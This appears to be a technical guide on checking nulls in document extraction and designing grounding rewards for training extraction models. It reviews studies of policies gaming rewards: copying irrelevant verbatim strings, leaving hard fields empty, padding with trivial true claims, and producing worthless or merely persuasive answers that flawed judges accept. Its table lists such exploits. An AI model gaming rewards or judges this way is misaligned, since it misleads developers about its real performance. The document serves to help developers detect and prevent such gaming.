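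Developers should also test for the opposite error by asking for values they know are absent. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) gave three commercial question-answering systems 1,000 documents and 1,000 questions, 18 of which the documents couldn't answer. When the systems answered, they were 97% to 98% accurate. On the 18 unanswerable questions, CustomGPT.ai's system answered 17% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and Google's 98%. Many of these answers were true and came from the models' training, so a test of accuracy alone would have counted them as correct. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, although OpenAI's system came first in their overall score. In pilot runs, a third of the CustomGPT.ai system's failures were refusals to answer when it had retrieved the answer, so developers need both tests.

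### Four kinds of null

A null can stand for several situations, and each one calls for different evidence.

| Reason | Example | What a checker should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| not stated | the services agreement has no governing-law clause | a record of the search |
| stated to be none | a contract says "The Supplier charges no set-up fee" | a quotation |
| unreadable | a stain covers the date on a scanned form | the page and the position of the unreadable text |
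| not applicable | months from transplant to relapse, for a patient who never had a transplant | the fact that rules the field out, with its own quotation |

"Stated to be none" is the easiest case to check, because a passage in the document supports it. Often the field should hold a value instead of null. If the document states that there is no set-up fee, the fee should be 0, and if it states that there is no exclusivity, the exclusivity field should be false.

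ACIE may return a null because the value is in a document it didn't read. It excludes scanned documents when the OCR quality is too low, which removes 10.3% of the documents for the median patient and 52% for the worst case in the hospital's sample. For that worst case, a null shows at most that the value isn't in the other 48%. The system should list the excluded documents next to the null so that a reviewer can open the one most likely to contain the answer.

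A program can check whether a field is "not applicable" by comparing it with a related field. The Essen form asks for the number of months from a stem-cell transplant to relapse or progression, and a separate yes-or-no field asks whether the patient had a transplant before then. If the answer is no, the number of months should be null. If the answer is yes, a null means the system missed a date or the record doesn't give one, and a person should check the record.

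An extraction system needs a rule for blank form fields. *RealDocBench* (2026), a test on mortgage, medical and other business documents, includes blank fields among its difficult questions, and Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues describe inventing a value for a blank field as the typical error on dense forms. A system can cite the printed label for a blank field, such as "Date of birth", so that the reviewer can see the empty space beside it. An unticked box is more ambiguous, since it can mean "no" or that the person skipped the question. For some fields, LlamaIndex's benchmark accepts either false or null, but a developer has to decide which one the record should use.

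The model can return the reason for a null in a second field. That reason is also model output, so a program should check it against the evidence in the table. If the model gives "stated to be none" without a quotation, or "not stated" when the search record lists unread pages, the field should go to a reviewer.

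## EAGER: training a model on grounding rewards

How a checker scores values and nulls matters most when a model trains on the scores. In *EAGER*, Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained GoLLIE-7B, a small open model, to extract events from news, medical and cybersecurity texts. They based part of the training on a verbatim check.

An event has a trigger, which is the word that expresses it, and arguments, which are the people, things and times involved. In the amendment to the services agreement, the trigger is "replace", and the arguments could be "The parties", "ninety (90)", "sixty (60)" and "10 January 2026".

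For each training text, the policy writes four outputs and a program scores them. Training then makes the outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

### The grounding reward

The formula for the grounding reward is

R_grd = ½ (s_trigger + s_argument),

where s_trigger is the share of the output's triggers that occur verbatim in the text, and s_argument is the same share for its arguments. If the output has no events, both shares count as zero. If it has events but no arguments, s_argument is zero and the reward is at most ½.

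The formula does not include event types or roles, so a value in the wrong field gets full credit. An output that swaps the old and new notice periods in the amendment still scores 1.

Scoring an empty output as zero stops the policy from getting a full score by returning nothing. But it also gives zero to an output that is correctly empty, while an invented event made of copied words can score 1. In M2E2, one of the seven datasets, at least 4,908 of the 6,013 texts contain no event. This may not have affected the experiment. The training prompts always include the definition of an event type that the text contains, which suggests that the team trained only on texts with events. The scoring rule would matter for a field such as `governing_law`, where null is often correct.

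### What the reward changed

Adjali and colleagues use six rewards. Their baseline uses only the format and accuracy rewards and averages 27.36 F1 over the seven datasets. They then added each of the other rewards to the baseline separately.

| Reward | What earns it | Uses gold labels? | Average F1 when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| format | output that a program can parse | no | in the baseline |
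| accuracy | correct triggers, event types, arguments and roles | yes | in the baseline |
| grounding | triggers and arguments that occur verbatim | no | 28.73 |
| over-generation | no more events and arguments than the gold label has | yes | 28.78 |
| coverage | at least as many events and arguments as the gold label has | yes | 28.45 |
| span precision | arguments that are no longer than the gold ones | yes | 28.99 |

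With all six rewards, the average reached 30.79. The grounding reward alone added 1.37 points, but it helped on four datasets and hurt on the other three. Without M2E2, which gained 6.5 points, the average gain would have been about half a point.

Adding the grounding reward increased missing arguments by 2,422, more than any other setting did, while using all six rewards increased them by 956. F1 still rose because the baseline's main fault was returning too many arguments, and every added reward removed at least 2,086 superfluous ones.

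The grounding reward, which checks for verbatim matches, did surprisingly little to reduce invented text beyond what the other rewards achieved. The number of triggers and arguments that don't occur in the source fell by between 152 and 196 in every setting, including those without a grounding reward.

### Why leaving arguments out pays

Suppose the policy extracts the amendment correctly but writes the date as 2026-01-10. Three of its four arguments occur verbatim, so s_argument is 3/4 and the reward is ½ (1 + 3/4) = 0.875. If the policy drops the date, s_argument rises to 3/3 and the reward to 1. Copying "10 January 2026" would also earn 1, so the reward doesn't favor including the date over omitting it.

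The same arithmetic discourages adding an uncertain argument when all the others match. If all three arguments already match, adding a fourth that matches with probability p gives an expected share of (3 + p)/4, which is below 1 unless the match is certain.

The accuracy reward has the opposite effect, encouraging the policy to return arguments it is unsure of. Suppose the gold label has four arguments and the policy has three of them right. Stopping there gives an F1 of 6/7, or 0.86. Adding a fourth gives 1 if it is right and 0.75 if it is wrong, so adding it raises the expected reward when its chance of being right is above 43%. If the developer adds the grounding reward to this F1, and wrong arguments don't occur in the text, that threshold rises to 62%, and the policy does better to leave out an argument with a 50% chance of being right.

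The real thresholds will differ, because EAGER combines six F1 scores and rescales every reward before adding them. For each reward, it subtracts the average score of the four outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Adjali and colleagues do this to stop one reward from dominating the others, but it also magnifies small differences. If three outputs score 1 for grounding and the fourth scores 0.875, the fourth is rescaled to about 1.7 standard deviations below average, the same as if it had scored 0.

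This calculation probably explains only part of the increase. Missing arguments rose by at least 430 in every setting, even with the coverage reward. The number of omissions was also far larger than the drop in invented text, so the policy must have omitted many arguments that it could have copied correctly.

### What the gold labels prevented

Adjali and colleagues always used the accuracy reward alongside the grounding reward, so a policy that copied irrelevant text would have scored badly overall.

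The coverage reward alone would not have prevented this, because it compares only the number of events and arguments with the gold label. Suppose the gold label for the amendment has one event with four arguments. A policy could return the trigger "sign" with the arguments "Clause 7", "annual fee", "plc" and "exclusivity". If the schema allows the event type, this output would get the full reward for format, grounding, coverage and over-generation. Only the accuracy and span-precision rewards compare the extracted words with the correct ones.

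### Rewards without gold labels

Without gold labels, a grounding reward cannot distinguish relevant strings from irrelevant ones, so a policy could earn the reward by filling fields with single digits copied from the contract.

Asking for a quotation with each value doesn't help much if the quotation can be any length. The policy could quote the entire services agreement for every field. That quotation would appear in the document and contain any value copied from it. It would also give a support judge all the evidence it needs for the correct values, but it wouldn't show a reviewer where to look.

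Yao, Wang and colleagues observed a related problem in models that answer questions about images (*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In one task, the model had to decide whether a question was safe to answer. The researchers first rewarded answers that contained keywords from a reference answer, then added a reward for mentioning visual evidence, which a program also checked by keyword. A much larger model, not used in training on this task, judged what share of outputs gamed the reward. Adding the evidence reward increased that share slightly at all four model sizes, for example from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest model and from 11.9% to 14.1% for the largest. The researchers attribute the increases to models naming objects without using them as evidence.

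Repetition is another risk. *Look as You Think* (2025) trains a model to draw a box around the evidence for each reasoning step. It warns that the model may repeat the same box to collect the reward, and adds a term that encourages different boxes.

A poorly written reward program can count the policy's own text as evidence. *SEEDS* (2026) trains a search agent whose output contains both retrieved documents and its own text, so its reward program reads only the passages that the search software inserted. A reward program for extraction should similarly search only the source document, not the whole prompt, because the prompt's examples also contain plausible values.

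| Exploit | Status |
|---|---|
| copy any source string | deduced for field extraction; Yao and colleagues observed the keyword version |
| choose very short strings | deduced |
| quote a whole page | deduced |
| leave hard fields empty | observed as missing arguments by Adjali and colleagues, despite gold labels; deduced for training without them |
| repeat the same evidence | a risk that *Look as You Think* warns about |
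| present its own words as evidence | a risk that *SEEDS* guards against |

### Faithful statements that add nothing

A support judge can reject an irrelevant string, so it closes some of these loopholes. But a policy can still earn reward with statements that are true and useless.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason about a passage and answer a question. Their method, FaithRL, uses an entailment model to check every sentence of the reasoning. A sentence earns 1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not. The models learned to write sentences that were faithful to the passage but added no information.

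The researchers changed the reward in three ways:

- A supported sentence that closely resembles an earlier one loses 0.2 points for the first repeat, 0.4 for the second, and so on until it earns nothing.
- Repeated phrases incur a separate penalty.
- Sentences earn these rewards only if the final answer is correct. If it is wrong, every sentence gets −1.

EAGER tests the two penalties on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's average answer score was 62.3 with the full method, 61.1 without the penalty for similar sentences, and 54.7 without the penalty for repeated phrases, so literal repetition was evidently the bigger problem.

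Rewarding only the final answer is risky because it can make answers less grounded. When Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, its average answer score rose slightly, from 69.3 to 69.9, but the share of answers supported by the passage fell from 90.1% to 81.8%. With FaithRL, the average score was 73.7 and the supported share was 91.5%.

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in training a medical model. A simple reward subtracts the share of claims that are false or unconfirmed. If 2 of 10 claims are wrong, the model can halve its error rate by adding 10 true but trivial claims. It can also give shorter, more cautious answers that leave out useful advice.

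EAGER's reward groups claims with nearly the same meaning and counts each group once, so paraphrases no longer dilute the errors. It also weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, which is meant to make the central claims count more. This weighting seems less reliable than the grouping, because a trivial claim with a sentence to itself will closely match that sentence and can get a high weight, while an important claim in a long sentence may get a lower one.

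To discourage excessive caution, the reward applies almost none of the penalty for false claims until an answer scores well on the medical task. The penalty has less than 1% of its full strength at a task score of 0.75 out of 1, half at 0.85 and over 99% at 0.95. The complete method reduced the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and lowered the score on a medical benchmark only from 66.2 to 65.1. In extraction, this kind of threshold could let the policy invent values with almost no penalty on difficult documents, where it rarely scores well.

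Both studies concern prose, and Dou and colleagues check claims against medical literature instead of a supplied document. A record with a fixed set of fields leaves less room for padding. But if a schema includes lists, a policy could add many easy items to hide a few wrong ones.

### Learning to please the judge

A support judge also makes mistakes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's mistakes a policy exploits. They trained a small model on maths problems, using judges to compare each answer with a reference. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

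The researchers estimated each flaw's exposure before training:

exposure = responses per training step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. A serious flaw does little harm at first if the policy almost never triggers it.

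The same estimate could guide tests of an extraction judge. Suppose training uses 256 responses per step. If the policy quotes a whole page in 1% of them and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is 2.3. If the policy swaps the two companies in 0.2% of responses and the judge always accepts the swap, the exposure is 0.5. Whole-page quotation would then be the more urgent problem, even though the judge is worse at detecting swaps.

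Exploitation happened only on hard problems. When only one response in a group of eight earns a reward, it gets an advantage of about 2.5, which strongly reinforces it, compared with about 0.5 for each rewarded response when six of the eight earn one. In extraction, a judge's mistakes would therefore do the most damage on hard fields, where the policy produces few correct answers to offset the false ones.

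Exploitation was more likely than usual in these experiments because the researchers had first fine-tuned the policy to produce the worthless answers. The three main runs without this preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps. But fixing one flaw may not be enough. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and the policy exploited a different one each time.

Policies can also become more persuasive without such preparation. In one run in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the judge accepted 65.2% of maths answers before training and 81.3% after, while the share that were correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%. The judge's pass rate rose in three of five runs. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies earned very high rewards from small judges while a much larger judge scored them lower and lower. Using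 small judges that reasoned before scoring delayed and reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

A verifier that works out its own answer before comparing, as EviSearch's does, is less likely to accept a convincing wrong answer. When *More Convincing, Not More Correct* used such a verifier for the reward, the verifier accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers, and its pass rate stayed close to the true accuracy. But preventing gaming doesn't ensure that the policy learns the task. Accuracy didn't clearly improve, ending slightly higher in one of three runs and slightly lower in the other two.

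### Gates and weighted sums

The way a developer combines rewards determines whether good evidence can compensate for a wrong answer. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, prevent this by multiplying the rewards. Their model answers questions about long documents and gives verbatim quotations as evidence. A program finds the region of the page that best matches each quotation. A judge then sees images of those regions and gives scores from 0 to 5 for the answer (a), the relevance of the evidence (e_rel) and its coverage (e_cov). The reward is

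r = (a / 5) × (e_rel + e_cov) / 10.

The judge receives the page but not the quotation, so a fluent quotation that leads to the wrong region gets little reward. The table compares the product with an equally weighted sum.

| Output | Answer | Evidence | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right answer, good evidence | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| right answer, poor evidence | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
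| wrong answer, perfect evidence | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

If the answer and evidence scores were added, a record that wrongly names Orrin Foods plc as the supplier could earn half marks just for quoting the agreement's opening line. Multiplying the scores gives that record zero, so the evidence counts only if the answer is right.

Training raised the share of questions with both a good answer and adequate evidence from 22.4% to 33.8%, as judged by a different model. The trained model also found 51.3% of the necessary evidence regions, measured against human annotations without a judge. These results are good evidence that a reward based on quotations can improve citations, but they don't isolate the effect of the gate. The reward still requires a gold answer, though not gold evidence.

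*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents to write answers with citations. One part of its reward is a weighted sum, with 60% for support for the claims and 40% for the structure of the citations, so well-formed citations that support nothing could still score up to 0.4 on that part. The judge's instructions also describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to the source, which probably encourages copying.

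A gate works poorly if the policy almost never gets a field right, because nearly every output scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce. Liu and colleagues chose the smallest model that could already produce citations reliably. A developer could also start with easier documents, or use a gate only for conditions the policy can usually meet, such as quoting text that occurs in the source.

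### Coverage terms and length limits

A coverage term should penalize an unjustified null. *DR Tulu* (2025), another system for training research agents, shows how a judge can do this without gold labels. When a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one, and if it did, the claim gets a recall score of zero. The equivalent for extraction would be to search the document whenever the policy returns null and withhold the reward if a judge finds a value. However, if the judge missed a clause, the policy would be rewarded for missing it too.

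The remedy for whole-page quotations depends on whether gold evidence exists. *Veri-R1* (2025), which trains models to verify claims, scores the selected evidence by its intersection over union with the gold evidence, the same measure ExtractBench uses for page boxes. A policy that selects 40 sentences, including the two correct ones, scores 2/40, or 0.05. The policy also gets the full reward for a "support" or "refute" verdict only if it has found all the gold evidence. Without gold evidence, a developer can reward short evidence directly, as *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) does alongside a reward for correct answers.

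EAGER's span-precision reward has a strict length penalty. If the gold argument is "Orrin Foods plc" and the policy returns "and Orrin Foods plc", three of the four words match, which gives 0.75. The program then subtracts 1/3 for the extra word, which leaves 0.42. With two extra words, the score is zero. The written definition also sets this reward to zero when no argument is too long, so, taken literally, a slightly long argument could earn more on this term than an exact one.

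In field extraction, a limit on quoted evidence should allow as much as the field needs. A one-sentence limit would make it impossible to support a notice period of 60 days but easy to support one of 90 days. A word limit that allows more than one quotation would suit such fields better.

### Planted fields with known answers

Developers can also get gold labels for training cheaply by generating documents from known values, as ExtractBench Pro does for testing. *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) used this method to train a small model to fill in records. A language model produced complete records, then wrote documents containing the same information surrounded by irrelevant remarks.

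EAGER's content reward compares the extracted record with the gold record, not with the source document. It averages the share of fields that match and the ratio of the two records' lengths. A record of the right length with every value wrong therefore earns half the maximum reward. Making the reward conditional on correct values would remove that loophole.

If the language model leaves a value out of a document it creates, the gold record still contains that value, and training rewards the policy for inventing it. Before training begins, a program should confirm that each document contains every planted value or the text needed to derive it.

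Developers can also use the clauses and amendments they plant for testing an extractor to train one. If a developer adds a governing-law clause to some real contracts and removes it from others, the model loses points both for missing a value and for inventing one. In other contracts, the developer could insert a second company near the supplier's name. Because the developer knows the right answer, they can also set the penalty for a wrong value, which determines how confident the model must be before answering is better than returning null. Varied wording matters even more in training than in testing, because the model may otherwise learn to recognize planted text rather than read contracts.

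### A checker kept out of training

A developer can't tell from the training reward alone that a policy is gaming it, so they need another measure. Lyu and colleagues used a program to compare the answers with gold labels, and didn't use its results as a reward. Liu and colleagues trained with a Qwen judge and evaluated with a Gemini judge.

A second judge isn't enough if it shares the training judge's weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a judge from another model family accepted 34.5% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 61.7% afterwards, although the policy had never trained against that judge. A held-out checker should therefore work differently from the training judge. Human labels on a few hundred fields are probably the best choice, and planted documents that the policy hasn't trained on can supplement them.

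The model used for evaluation also has to be separate from the judge used in training. Yao and colleagues report that adding a model judge's assessment of the evidence reduced gaming on chart questions from 10.0% to 8.5%, and they contrast this with the increase under keyword checks. But the same model served as both training judge and evaluator, so part of the improvement may come from the policy learning that model's preferences. The two results also come from different tasks, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the type of check.

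Yao and colleagues' method for choosing outputs to inspect is still useful. They compare the trained policy with the model it started from and look at the outputs whose reward went up. In several settings, gaming was more common among those outputs than among all outputs, which suggests that training was reinforcing it. A developer could run both models on the same contracts and have a person read the fields whose grounding score rose the most.

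If the developer uses the hidden checker to choose among many versions of the policy, they may pick one that just happens to suit that checker. The final measurement therefore needs labelled documents that were not used to train the policy or choose the version.
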